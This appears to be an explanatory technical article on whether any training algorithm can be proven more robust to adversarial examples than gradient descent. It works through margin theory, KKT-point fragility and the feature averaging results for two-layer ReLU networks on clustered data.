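# Provably robust training of neural networks: can an algorithm be guaranteed to beat gradient descent?

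## What would it mean to be provably more robust than gradient descent?

An image classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers, one per pixel, and returns a label. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, though it labeled the original correctly. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that neural networks have adversarial examples, and that on some datasets people could not tell the two images apart. Provably robust training is the attempt to find a training method with a mathematical proof that the classifiers it produces resist these changes. The baseline is gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, which repeatedly makes a small change to the weights (the network's adjustable numbers) in a direction that lowers the error on the training data.

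Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) tested about the simplest case in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They trained logistic regression, a model with one weight per pixel, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of scanned digits. It got 1.6% of them wrong. Then they shifted every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 (no ink) to 1 (full ink), in whichever direction pushed the model towards the wrong answer. The error rate rose to 99%, although people can still read the altered digits easily.

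The model multiplies each pixel by its weight and adds up the results. If there are $n$ pixels and the weights have average size $m$, then moving each pixel by $\epsilon$ in the damaging direction moves the total by $\epsilon m n$. The effect grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so at $\epsilon = 0.25$ the total moves by $196m$. Random noise of the same size moves the total much less than a deliberately chosen change, because the noise mostly cancels out in the sum.

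Goodfellow and colleagues thought that the same near-linear behaviour explains why deep networks fail, but that explanation has held up less well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a lot of non-linear behaviour even within a small perturbation of an input, and more in the attack direction than in a random one. The digits example therefore shows how the effect can arise, but not how it does arise in larger networks.

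### The network, the loss and two kinds of accuracy

Theorems about robust training mostly concern something much smaller than a modern network, the two-layer ReLU network. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, use a typical set-up. The input $x$ is a vector of $d$ numbers, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the network is

$$f_\theta(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{M} a_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\langle w_j,x\rangle+b_j),\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z).$$

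Each term of the sum is one neuron. It takes the inner product of the input with its own weight vector $w_j$, adds a bias $b_j$, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The coefficients $a_j$ combine the neurons into one score, whose sign is the predicted label. The symbol $\theta$ stands for all the trainable numbers.

The logistic loss turns a score into a measure of error: $\ell(q)=\log(1+e^{-q})$, where $q=y f_\theta(x)$ is positive exactly when the prediction is right. The loss shrinks as $q$ grows but never reaches zero. Averaging over $n$ training examples gives the training loss $\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_i \ell(y_i f_\theta(x_i))$, and gradient descent repeats the step

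$$\theta^{(t+1)}=\theta^{(t)}-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta^{(t)})$$

with a small step size $\eta$. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, $d\theta/dt=-\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)$. Nobody trains a network that way, but it spares the theorist from tracking a step size, and many of the proofs are about the flow.

Clean accuracy is the ordinary kind, the probability that the network is right on a fresh input from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$:

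$$\mathrm{Acc}(f_\theta)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathrm{sgn}\,f_\theta(x)=y\big].$$

Robust accuracy at radius $r$ counts an input only if the network is right on it under every perturbation $\rho$ of length at most $r$:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{rob}}(f_\theta;r)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,\mathrm{sgn}\,f_\theta(x+\rho)=y\ \text{ for all } \|\rho\|\le r\,\big].$$

The robust radius is the largest $r$ at which this is at least $1-\varepsilon(d)$, for some $\varepsilon(d)$ that goes to zero as the dimension $d$ grows. Length here is Euclidean, whereas the attack on the digits limited the change to each pixel separately (the max norm). A shift of 0.25 in all 784 pixels has Euclidean length 7.

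Clean accuracy is an average over naturally occurring inputs, but attackers don't choose inputs that way. The *Learning Theory* agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) makes the general point that a safety argument based on average behaviour gives no high assurance if an attacker can force a model into rare but unsafe states. Robust accuracy is arguably too strict, since it counts a perturbation as a failure even if nobody could find it. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) therefore counts a classifier as broken only when an efficient attacker can produce the bad input. This objection has little force against the result of Li and colleagues, because their attack is a single explicit direction that anyone who knows the data can write down.

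### Adversarial training

The obvious response is to train on the perturbed inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave this its standard form, a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation. For the logistic loss and Euclidean perturbations it reads

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\rho\|\le r}\ \ell\big(y f_\theta(x+\rho)\big)\Big].$$

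The inner maximisation looks for the worst perturbation of each input, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those perturbed inputs. The usual method for the inner maximisation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts within distance $r$ of the input and takes a few steps in the direction that raises the loss. Whenever a step leaves the allowed region, PGD moves back to the nearest point inside it.

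A low value of this objective is already a guarantee. If some allowed perturbation fools the network on an input, the worst-case loss there is at least $\log 2\approx 0.69$, so an average worst-case loss of 0.0069 means that at most 1% of inputs can be fooled. However, PGD returns a bad perturbation without proving that it is the worst one. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images and kept getting nearly the same loss. This is decent evidence that the losses PGD finds are close to the worst case, but they concede that isolated, much worse perturbations could exist. Their best networks kept above 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, against the strongest attacks they tried, but these results don't guarantee the same accuracy against other attacks.

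### Implicit bias and the margin

A network with more weights than training examples can usually fit the examples in many ways. The fit it reaches depends on the training algorithm, and an algorithm's tendency to reach one kind of solution is called its implicit bias.

Linear classifiers are the best-understood case. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that when a linear boundary can separate the two classes, gradient descent on the logistic loss tends towards the boundary with the largest margin, which is the distance to the nearest training points. This happens because an example's effect on the weights shrinks exponentially as its score grows, so late in training only the examples nearest the boundary still matter. The gap to the best boundary shrinks extremely slowly, like $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps, so halving it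 requires squaring the number of steps.

For a linear classifier, Euclidean robustness is the distance to the boundary. In the limit, gradient descent makes a linear classifier as robust as possible on the training points by this measure, so no other algorithm can beat it there. When the change to each pixel is limited instead, according to *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021), the most robust linear classifier is the one found by coordinate descent, which updates one weight at a time. Changing only the optimiser can therefore provably improve robustness. It is harder to establish whether it can do so in a network, where the boundary is curved.

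In a network, the margin on a training set is the smallest value of $y_i f_\theta(x_i)$. That number alone means little, because doubling every weight and bias in a two-layer ReLU network (with both layers trainable) multiplies the score by four and changes no prediction. The sensible comparison fixes the scale, either by dividing out the size of the weights or by asking for the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1:

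$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f_\theta(x_i)\ge 1\ \text{ for all } i.$$

A KKT point (after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker) of this problem is a setting of the weights that meets all the constraints and passes the first-order test for a minimum. The test requires that $\theta=\sum_i\lambda_i\nabla_\theta\big(y_i f_\theta(x_i)\big)$, where no $\lambda_i$ is negative and $\lambda_i=0$ unless example $i$ has a score of exactly 1. This means that the pull toward smaller weights is exactly balanced by the examples that only just meet their constraint, and the other examples contribute nothing. ReLU has a kink at zero, so the gradient needs a slightly generalised definition. A KKT point need not be even a local minimum, just as a flat spot on a curve need not be the bottom of a valley.

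Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, connected this to training. Once gradient flow has reduced the training loss enough that the network classifies every example correctly, the direction of the weight vector approaches KKT points of the margin problem. Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky later showed that this direction converges. Lyu and Li hoped this would improve robustness. The normalised margin, divided by a constant that measures how fast the network's output can change, is a lower bound on the distance from a training input to the boundary, and in their experiments longer training did make networks noticeably more robust. But a lower bound can lie far below the true distance. The margin problem also keeps the weights small, which does not by itself protect a network against an attacker who changes the input. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir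 (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that on some datasets every KKT point is fragile even though a robust network exists.

### The open problem and three tests

Vardi and colleagues end their paper by asking whether other optimisation methods have an implicit bias towards robust networks. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2024) predicts that variants of gradient descent that measure step length in another norm will favour a large margin in that norm, but it does not prove this for networks.

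A precise version of the question is a separation result. Take a family of data distributions in each dimension $d$. An algorithm $A$ receives labelled examples from one member of the family, without knowing which. It beats gradient descent at radius $r$ if, with probability approaching 1 over the draw of the examples and the random starting weights,

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{rob}}(f_A;r)\to 1\quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{rob}}(f_{\mathrm{GD}};r)\to 0\quad\text{as } d\to\infty.$$

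The statement has to cover a family of distributions because, for one fixed distribution, a program could satisfy it by ignoring its data and printing a robust network worked out beforehand.

Proving that an algorithm is more robust than gradient descent requires a limit on gradient descent's robustness and a proof that the other algorithm exceeds it. Li and colleagues have supplied the limit for data in $k$ clusters with mutually perpendicular centres of length $\sqrt d$. Gradient descent has robust accuracy near 0 at a radius of order $\sqrt{d/k}$, while some two-layer ReLU network keeps it near 1 up to order $\sqrt d$. The robust radius could therefore improve by a factor of about $\sqrt k$, or tenfold for a hundred clusters, ignoring constants. The remaining step is to find an algorithm that provably achieves some of this improvement, and three tests determine whether such a proof would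 answer the question.

- Does the algorithm use the same data as gradient descent? Li and colleagues also proved that gradient descent itself reaches a radius of order $\sqrt d$ if each example comes with the name of its cluster. This is worth knowing for anyone who can get such labels, but the labels carry information that the original training set lacked.
- Does it train the same network? Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, replaced the ReLU with a polynomial version and proved that plain gradient flow then gives a robust network on clustered data. The training algorithm is the old one and the architecture is new, so the result leaves open whether better training could have rescued the ReLU network.
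- Does it finish in polynomial time, meaning that the number of operations grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem? If time is free, the problem nearly disappears.

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, explain why. Suppose the family comes with a finite list of classifiers that contains a robust one for every member. For each classifier, a learner can count the training examples that some allowed perturbation would make it misclassify, then keep the classifier with the lowest count. The number of examples needed grows only logarithmically with the length of the list, so a list of $2^d$ classifiers requires roughly $d$ examples. But the learner must also check all $2^d$ classifiers, which is already infeasible at $d=100$.

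The same authors built a task that seems to have no shortcut. A simple linear separator can learn it quickly in the ordinary, non-robust sense, and a modest number of examples contains enough information to learn it robustly. Yet every algorithm that uses its data only through approximate averages needs exponentially many queries to learn it robustly, even at a small radius. This class includes logistic regression and stochastic gradient descent, which uses random batches of the data. It excludes nearest-neighbour methods, but it is broad enough that nobody should expect an efficient algorithm with a guarantee on all distributions. A proof that one algorithm is more robust than another therefore has to specify the family of distributions it covers.

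Adversarial training takes the same examples and the same network as gradient descent, but in general there is no proof that it finds a robust network in polynomial time. Before turning to experiments, Mądry and colleagues themselves wrote that it was not clear whether one could find a good solution in reasonable time.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

A proof that a robust network exists usually constructs one. Vardi and colleagues do this with one neuron per training example. Goodfellow and colleagues had argued more loosely that a large enough network can represent almost any function, including robust ones, but that this doesn't guarantee training will find one. For photographs, the best evidence that a robust classifier exists is that people seem to classify them fairly robustly.

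Proving that a robust classifier exists does not prove that an algorithm can learn it from finite data. Bubeck and colleagues cite a result by Schmidt and colleagues about two well-separated Gaussian clouds of points in $d$ dimensions. A single example is enough to learn to classify new points well, but robustness to perturbations of constant size in the max norm takes on the order of $\sqrt d$ examples. A robust classifier exists in this setting, but a learner with too few examples cannot identify it.

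Even with enough examples, a given algorithm may or may not find the robust network. A separation result is a claim about whether algorithm $A$ will find it. The claim is made before any training and covers nearly all training runs on nearly all samples.

A certificate is a proof, produced after training, that a classifier's prediction on one particular input stays the same under all perturbations up to a stated size. Certified defences are methods that supply such proofs, which a user can check without any theory of how training works. A certificate does not cover other inputs or other networks trained by the same algorithm. Even certifying a thousand inputs on an adversarially trained network would not prove that adversarial training produces more robust networks than gradient descent.

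## Why does gradient descent miss a robust network that exists?

The proofs concern data in which each class contains several groups of similar inputs and the labels don't reveal the groups. For example, if handwritten digits are labelled only as odd or even, each class contains five different digits, and a classifier can get the parity right without distinguishing a 1 from a 7. On data like this, gradient descent tends to produce neurons that respond to all the groups of a class at once. These neurons can classify ordinary inputs, but they leave the network vulnerable to an attack that a network with one neuron per group would withstand.

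### The multi-cluster model

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, studied data that comes in Gaussian clusters, and Li and colleagues use a simplified version of their model. It has $k$ cluster centres $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ in $d$-dimensional space. Each centre has length $\sqrt d$ and is perpendicular to all the others. Some clusters belong to the positive class (call this set $J_+$) and the rest to the negative class ($J_-$), and neither class is much larger than the other. To generate an example, pick a cluster $j$ at random and add Gaussian noise to its centre:

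$$x=\mu_j+\xi,\qquad \xi\sim\mathcal N(0,I_d),\qquad y=\begin{cases}+1 & j\in J_+\\ -1 & j\in J_-.\end{cases}$$

The training set contains $x$ and $y$ but not $j$.

The noise is about as long as the centre, with length around $\sqrt d$, but it does little harm to classification because its direction is random. The inner product of a centre with itself is $d$, while its inner product with the noise is typically around $\sqrt d$. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, $d=3072$, so these values are 3072 and about 55. A neuron with weight vector $\mu_j$ can therefore easily distinguish cluster $j$ from the others.

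The centres are far apart because no classifier could be robust, however it was trained, if positive and negative inputs lay close together. Here, the distance between any two centres is $\sqrt{2d}$, and no classifier can be robust to perturbations of half that size, $\sqrt{d/2}$. If an input from a positive cluster and one from a negative cluster have the same noise $\xi$, moving each halfway towards the other brings them to the same point. The classifier gives that point a single label, so it misclassifies at least one of the two perturbed inputs. If the classes have equally many clusters, pairing them up this way shows that robust accuracy at radius $\sqrt{d/2}$ can't exceed one half.

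### Two networks with the same clean accuracy

It is fairly easy to write down a two-layer ReLU network that gets close to this ceiling. Give each cluster its own neuron, with the cluster centre as its weight vector and a bias of $-d/2$:

$$f_{\mathrm{FD}}(x)=\sum_{j\in J_+}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\langle\mu_j,x\rangle-\tfrac d2\big)-\sum_{j\in J_-}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\langle\mu_j,x\rangle-\tfrac d2\big).$$

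For an input from cluster $i$, the inner product with $\mu_i$ is about $d$, so neuron $i$ outputs about $d/2$. The inner products with the other centres are near zero, so the other neurons are about $d/2$ below their threshold and output zero. A perturbation of length $r$ can change each inner product by at most $r\sqrt d$, so if $r$ is well below $\sqrt d/2$, neuron $i$ stays on and the rest stay off. Li and colleagues prove robustness at $r=\sqrt d/3$ for this network, and Frei and colleagues prove it at $\sqrt d/8$ for a similar one under looser assumptions about the data. Learning one centre per neuron is called feature decoupling.

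The alternative is feature averaging, where each neuron learns the average of all the centres in a class. Write $\mu_+$ for the average of the positive centres and $\mu_-$ for the average of the negative ones. The averaging network is

$$f_{\mathrm{FA}}(x)=|J_+|\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\langle\mu_+,x\rangle)-|J_-|\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\langle\mu_-,x\rangle).$$

An input from any positive cluster scores about $d$, and one from any negative cluster scores about $-d$. Like the decoupled network, this network classifies nearly all unperturbed inputs correctly.

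The difference shows up under attack. Let $S=\sum_{j\in J_+}\mu_j-\sum_{j\in J_-}\mu_j$ be the difference between the summed centres of the two classes. It is built from $k$ perpendicular vectors of length $\sqrt d$, so its length is $\sqrt{kd}$. Start at a positive cluster centre $\mu_i$ and move a distance $r$ directly against $S$. The positive part of the score falls by $|J_+|\,r\sqrt{d/k}$. The negative neuron, which was at zero, switches on and takes away another $|J_-|\,r\sqrt{d/k}$. Since $|J_+|+|J_-|=k$,

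$$f_{\mathrm{FA}}\Big(\mu_i-r\,\frac{S}{\sqrt{kd}}\Big)=d-r\sqrt{\tfrac dk}\,\big(|J_+|+|J_-|\big)=d-r\sqrt{kd}.$$

The averaging network's score reaches zero at $r=\sqrt{d/k}$, where the positive neuron is still on, so the formula holds. The score cannot reach zero at a shorter distance in any other direction, because it never changes by more than $\sqrt{kd}$ per unit of distance. The critical radius at a cluster centre is therefore exactly $\sqrt{d/k}$.

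With $d=3072$ and $k=10$, the sizes that Li and colleagues use in their simulations, the critical radius is about 17.5, against a ceiling of about 39.2. The ratio between the two is

$$\frac{\sqrt{d/2}}{\sqrt{d/k}}=\sqrt{\frac k2}.$$

| Number of clusters $k$ | Critical radius of the averaging network, $d=3072$ | Ceiling for any classifier | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 17.5 | 39.2 | 2.2 |
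| 50 | 7.8 | 39.2 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 39.2 | 7.1 |

Averaging doesn't reduce robustness when each class has only one cluster, because there is nothing to average. The loss of robustness grows with the number of clusters. The decoupled ReLU network doesn't quite reach the ceiling of $\sqrt{d/2}$, because at a distance of $\sqrt d/2\approx 27.7$ an attacker can switch off its only active neuron, which leaves a score of zero. Min and Vidal describe a network with a different activation function that does reach the ceiling.

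With ten clusters, moving the input a distance of 17.5 against $S$ changes its inner product with each centre by $d/k\approx 307$. In the decoupled network, the bias of $-d/2$ stops small changes in many directions from accumulating. The active neuron drops from 1536 to 1229 and the other nine stay far below their thresholds, so the answer doesn't change. Under the same attack, the averaging network adds up all ten changes, which total 3072, as large as its entire score.

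Real inputs are not exactly at a centre, but the noise makes little difference. It shifts the distance at which this attack succeeds by a random amount with standard deviation 1, so for ten clusters the label of nearly every input flips at a distance between 15 and 20. The noise in each input has a length of about 55, three times as long as the attack, yet it almost never changes the label.

### Why a large margin in weight space doesn't help

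Both networks can bring the training loss arbitrarily close to zero by scaling up their weights, so the loss alone doesn't explain why training would end at one and not the other. Gradient flow approaches KKT points of the margin problem from Section 1 (find the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1), so where training ends depends on that problem.

Vardi and colleagues give a simple example of how this can go wrong. The training set has $d$ points, all perpendicular and of length $\sqrt d$, half of them positive. Two networks each have one neuron per point. In one, each neuron has a negative bias, as in the decoupled network above. In the other, the biases are zero and the weight vectors are half as long. Both classify every training point correctly, with a score of magnitude exactly 1. The network without biases has smaller weights, so it does better on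 the margin problem. But a perturbation of length $2\sqrt2$ is enough to flip its answer on any training point, while the network with biases withstands perturbations of length up to about $\sqrt d/2$. Without biases, each training point lies exactly on the activation threshold of the neurons for all the other points, so a small perturbation can activate half the network.

The same comparison works in the cluster model. Suppose each class has the same number of clusters and the training data consists of the cluster centres. The margin problem minimises half the squared norm of all the weights and biases, and we can rescale each neuron's two layers against each other to make this as small as possible. The minimum after rescaling is $\sqrt{2k/d}$ for the averaging network, $k/\sqrt d$ for a network with one neuron per cluster and no biases, and about $k$ for the robust network with biases.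 For $d=3072$ and $k=10$, these are 0.08, 0.18 and 10. Biases make the objective much larger because the inputs have large norm. A weight vector of norm $1/\sqrt d$ can produce a score of 1, but a bias must be of order 1 to affect a score of that size.

However, gradient flow need not reach the cheapest solution, only a KKT point, so comparing costs does not prove anything about where training ends. Vardi and colleagues prove that all the KKT points are fragile on their data. At a KKT point the weights and bias of neuron $j$, which has output coefficient $a_j$, must satisfy

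$$w_j=a_j\sum_i\lambda_i y_i\phi_{ij}\,x_i,\qquad b_j=a_j\sum_i\lambda_i y_i\phi_{ij}.$$

The $\lambda_i$ are the same as in the KKT condition in Section 1. The factor $\phi_{ij}$ is 1 if neuron $j$ is on for example $i$, 0 if it is off, and any value in between if it is exactly at the threshold.

The equations for the weights and the bias have the same coefficients, which rules out the decoupled network. If the training points are the cluster centres and $w_j=\mu_j$, the coefficients on the examples from cluster $j$ must add up to 1 and the others must cancel out, so the bias is 1, but the decoupled network has a bias of $-d/2$. Rescaling the neuron doesn't remove this mismatch, because the weights and the bias scale together.

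To show that every KKT point is fragile, Vardi and colleagues assume $m$ training points of length $\sqrt d$ that are nearly perpendicular. If $p$ is the largest inner product (ignoring sign) between two different points, they need $m\le (d+1)/(3(p+1))$. They then take a positive training example and move it against the vector $\sum_i y_i x_i$, which plays the same role as $S$ above. The argument runs as follows:

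- The example starts with a score of exactly 1. If some example had a higher score, its $\lambda_i$ would be zero, and the only way to give it that score would be to have too much weight on another example, which leads to a contradiction.
- The positive neurons don't compensate for the attack. By the equation for $w_j$, a positive neuron is a sum of positive examples minus a sum of negative ones. Moving against $\sum_i y_i x_i$ therefore lowers its input.
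- The negative neurons bring the score down. Their inputs all rise, but some of these neurons may start out below the threshold, where a rise has no immediate effect. The KKT equations limit how far below they can be, so a short initial move brings them all up to the threshold. After that, every further step lowers the score.
- The total move is short. The negative neurons have to be strong enough to give the negative training examples a score of $-1$, so they must respond strongly to the attack as well. The score falls by at least 2, from 1 to $-1$ or below.

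If $c$ is the share of examples in the smaller class, the required perturbation has length $O(\sqrt{d/(c^2m)})$. For example, with around $\sqrt d/\log d$ points in random directions, a perturbation of order $d^{1/4}$ (up to logarithmic factors) flips every training example, even though another network would be robust to perturbations up to order $\sqrt d$.

The theorem applies only to the training points, whereas an attacker usually cares about new inputs. It also requires fewer training points than dimensions.

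### Extending the argument to new inputs

Frei and colleagues removed both restrictions by requiring the cluster centres, rather than the individual examples, to be nearly perpendicular. The training set can then be much larger than the dimension, because it can contain many examples from each cluster. Their theorem requires about $k\ln^2 d$ examples, enough for every cluster to appear at least once. It also caps the number of examples, but the cap grows faster than any power of $d$, so it matters little in practice. With centres in random directions and noise as strong as in the model above, the theorem allows up to about $\sqrt d$ clusters, ignoring logarithms.

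Under these conditions, with high probability over the training set, every KKT point classifies nearly all new inputs correctly. But there is a vector proportional to $S$, of length $O(\sqrt{d/(c^2k)})$, that flips the answer on nearly all of them, where $c$ is the share of clusters in the smaller class. This vector has the same direction as the one in the calculation for the averaging network, and for balanced classes its length is of the same order.

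The proof compares the network to the linear classifier with weight vector $\frac1d S$. That classifier gives typical inputs a score of order 1, and moving the input along $S$ changes the score at a rate of $\sqrt{k/d}$, so a move of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ is enough to flip the score's sign. A ReLU network could avoid this by being sensitive to only one cluster direction near each input, as the decoupled network is. Frei and colleagues show that a network at a KKT point cannot do this on the cluster data. The total weight that the positive neurons place on each positive cluster is of the same order for every such cluster, and the same holds for the negative neurons and clusters. A perturbation spread over all $k$ directions therefore changes the network's score at close to the linear classifier's rate.

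The result holds for a network of any width, so adding neurons does not fix the problem. It also holds for any starting weights from which gradient flow fits the training set. The attack depends only on the cluster centres and their labels. Someone who knows the data distribution can therefore prepare a single vector in advance and use it (with the appropriate sign) on almost any input to any network that gradient flow might converge to. This matches earlier empirical observations that one perturbation can fool a network on many inputs and that perturbations designed for one network often fool another.

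The nearest-neighbour rule gives an input the label of the closest training example. Frei and colleagues point out that when the noise is weak (a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$ in each coordinate), this rule also classifies new inputs correctly, and flipping its answer takes a perturbation of order $\sqrt d$. So the training set contains enough information for robust classification, and the problem isn't too hard to learn robustly in polynomial time. Of the three tests from Section 1, nearest neighbours meets two, since it uses the same data and runs in polynomial time, but it doesn't train the same network.

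Gradient flow reaches a KKT point only in the limit of infinite time, so the theorem doesn't apply to any particular moment in training. It also doesn't specify which KKT point training approaches or what the neurons look like there.

### The conjecture about the averaging network

Min and Vidal proposed a specific answer. They conjectured that if the clusters are tight, the training set and the network are large enough, and the starting weights are small enough, then gradient flow on a two-layer ReLU network ends up close to the averaging network. Close here means that, after multiplying the trained network by a suitable constant, its scores differ only slightly from those of $f_{\mathrm{FA}}$ at every point on a sphere. (The other half of the conjecture concerns their polynomial activation function, which Section 4 takes up.)

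In their argument, small starting weights split training into two phases. The neurons first change direction while staying small, then grow enough to fit the data once they have settled into a direction. The outcome therefore depends on which directions they turn towards early on.

If the training set consists of just the cluster centres, a positive neuron with weight vector $w$ turns approximately towards

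$$\sum_{j:\ \langle\mu_j,w\rangle>0} y_j\,\mu_j,$$

where $y_j$ is the label of cluster $j$. The sum includes every centre for which the neuron is on, and they all count equally. A centre that points almost exactly along $w$ has no more influence than one at nearly a right angle to it. This is because ReLU has a slope of 1 whenever it is on, no matter how strongly. A neuron that happens to start near one particular centre gets no extra pull towards it. For this simplified training set, Min and Vidal proved that a positive neuron that is already close to the average direction of the positive centres stays close to it until the end of the turning phase.

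This doesn't prove the full conjecture, because it doesn't show that neurons reach the average direction or that they stay there while they grow. Min and Vidal supported the rest with simulations. Their approach is somewhat less general than that of Frei and colleagues, who allow any starting weights, but it predicts much more concretely what training produces.

### Feature averaging after finitely many steps

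Li and colleagues proved a version of this prediction for actual gradient descent. Their network has $2m$ neurons, with $m$ proportional to $k$. Half have an output coefficient fixed at $+1/m$ (the positive neurons) and half at $-1/m$ (the negative neurons), so training changes only the first-layer weights and biases. The proof requires a dimension $d$ of at least order $k^{10}$, a number of examples $n$ of at least order $k^7$, a step size $\eta$ of at most order $1/d^2$ and very small random starting weights. Li and colleagues say they chose these conditions for convenience in the calculations and that they may not be the tightest possible. Section 3 discusses how realistic the conditions are.

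The theorem says that with probability approaching 1, after a suitable number of steps, every positive neuron has a weight vector close to

$$\lambda\sum_{j\in J_+}\frac{\mu_j}{d}$$

and every negative neuron has one close to the same expression with $J_-$. The number $\lambda$ is the same for all neurons and all clusters, and the biases are close to zero. Clean accuracy is nearly perfect. The collapse in robust accuracy that Section 1 mentioned, at a radius of order $\sqrt{d/k}$, follows from the form of these weights.

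To see why this happens, look at what a single step of gradient descent does to one neuron. Let $q_i=y_if_\theta(x_i)$ be the score of training example $i$, counted as positive when the prediction is right. For a positive neuron, the step is

$$w\ \leftarrow\ w+\frac{\eta}{nm}\sum_{i:\ \text{neuron on for }x_i} y_i\,g_i\,x_i,\qquad g_i=\frac1{1+e^{q_i}}.$$

For a negative neuron, the sum has the opposite sign. Each example in the neuron's own class pulls the weight vector towards itself, and each example in the other class pushes it away. The strength $g_i$ is between 0 and 1 and shrinks as the network becomes more confident about the example.

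Since every example is a cluster centre plus noise, the weight vector is always the starting vector plus some amount of each centre plus some amount of each example's noise. Let $\alpha_j$ be the inner product with $\mu_j$ that the neuron has picked up through the cluster-centre part. Feature averaging means that $\alpha_j$ is nearly the same for all clusters in the neuron's own class and nearly zero for all the others. In one step, $\alpha_j$ for a cluster in the neuron's own class grows by

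$$\frac{\eta d}{nm}\sum_{\substack{i\ \text{in cluster}\ j\\ \text{neuron on for}\ x_i}} g_i.$$

Clusters in the same class can end up with different values of $\alpha_j$ only if they have different numbers of examples, the neuron is on for different fractions of those examples, or the strengths $g_i$ differ. The proof shows that none of these differences is large enough to matter.

Each cluster has about $n/k$ training examples. Because $n$ is much larger than $k$, chance differences in cluster size are small relative to $n/k$.

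At the start, a neuron has random weights and is on for a somewhat random subset of the data, but with high probability every neuron is on for at least $n/(3km^2)$ examples in each cluster. The network's scores are all near zero, so every $g_i$ is close to $1/2$. The first step then adds some of every centre in the neuron's own class to its weights and subtracts some of every centre in the other class. The proof relies on the starting weights being too small to outweigh this step. Afterwards, the neuron is on for every training example in its own class, and its output on the other class stays negligible.

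To learn a single cluster, a neuron must be off for the other clusters of its class. After one step of gradient descent, no neuron meets this condition, so specialisation is no longer possible.

**The strength of the pull.** Suppose the examples in one cluster have a score of 1 and those in another have a score of 2. Then $g_i$ is about 0.27 for the first cluster and 0.12 for the second, so the first pulls more than twice as hard. Because the centres are perpendicular, this extra pull mostly raises the first cluster's own score, which catches up with the second's. Li and colleagues prove that the gap between the scores of any two training examples stays below a bound that goes to zero as $k$ grows. Niladri Chatterji and Philip Long first used this kind of balancing argument for linear classifiers, and other researchers later extended it to networks that learn a single feature.

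The last two points depend on each other. While the neurons stay on, the network's score on the training data is approximately linear in the weights, so the proof can track the gaps between scores. The pulls, in turn, keep the neurons on as long as the scores stay balanced. Li and colleagues therefore prove both points together by induction over the steps, using the small starting weights to prove the first step.

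Once all the clusters contribute equally, the $\alpha_j$ share a common value $\lambda$, which is roughly the score of each training example. Each step then increases $\lambda$ by an amount roughly proportional to $e^{-\lambda}$, so $\lambda$ grows as the logarithm of the number of steps. The noise in each example contributes only about $k/n$ times as much as a cluster centre, because about $n/k$ examples share each centre, while each example has its own noise.

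The biases also stay small, for much the same reason as at a KKT point. An example with strength $g_i$ changes a neuron's bias in proportion to $g_i$, but changes the neuron's inner product with the example's cluster centre in proportion to $g_i d$. With two classes of equal size, the bias of a neuron ends up around $k/(2d)$ times $\lambda$. For $k=10$ and $d=3072$, this is a positive bias of about 0.16% of $\lambda$, whereas the robust network would need a negative bias of half of $\lambda$.

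An example's cluster affects the update only through the example's score and whether the neuron is on. When these are equal, gradient descent treats two clusters with the same label identically. Separating them is also unnecessary for reducing the training loss, since averaging already drives the loss towards zero.

### How long the result lasts

The theorem covers any number of steps $T$ in the range

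$$\Omega(1/\eta)\ \le\ T\ \le\ \exp\big(\tilde O(\sqrt k)\big),$$

where $\Omega$ hides a constant factor and $\tilde O$ also hides logarithmic ones. The lower end is where $\lambda$ has certainly grown large enough for the network to classify new inputs correctly. Since the step size is at most of order $1/d^2$ and $d$ is at least of order $k^{10}$, the lower end is at least of order $k^{20}$. An exponential in $\sqrt k$ eventually overtakes any power of $k$, but $k$ has to be very large before it does, so the theorem is really about the limit of many clusters.

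The constants also matter when there are few clusters. The attack in the proof has length $4\sqrt{d/k}$ when the two classes have equally many clusters, four times the exact critical radius of the averaging network. With ten clusters and $d=3072$ that is about 70, well above the ceiling of 39.2 for any classifier, so an attack of that length doesn't show a weakness specific to gradient descent. The attack drops below the ceiling only with more than 32 clusters. For small $k$, the exact calculation for the averaging network is a better guide, provided that training does reach that network.

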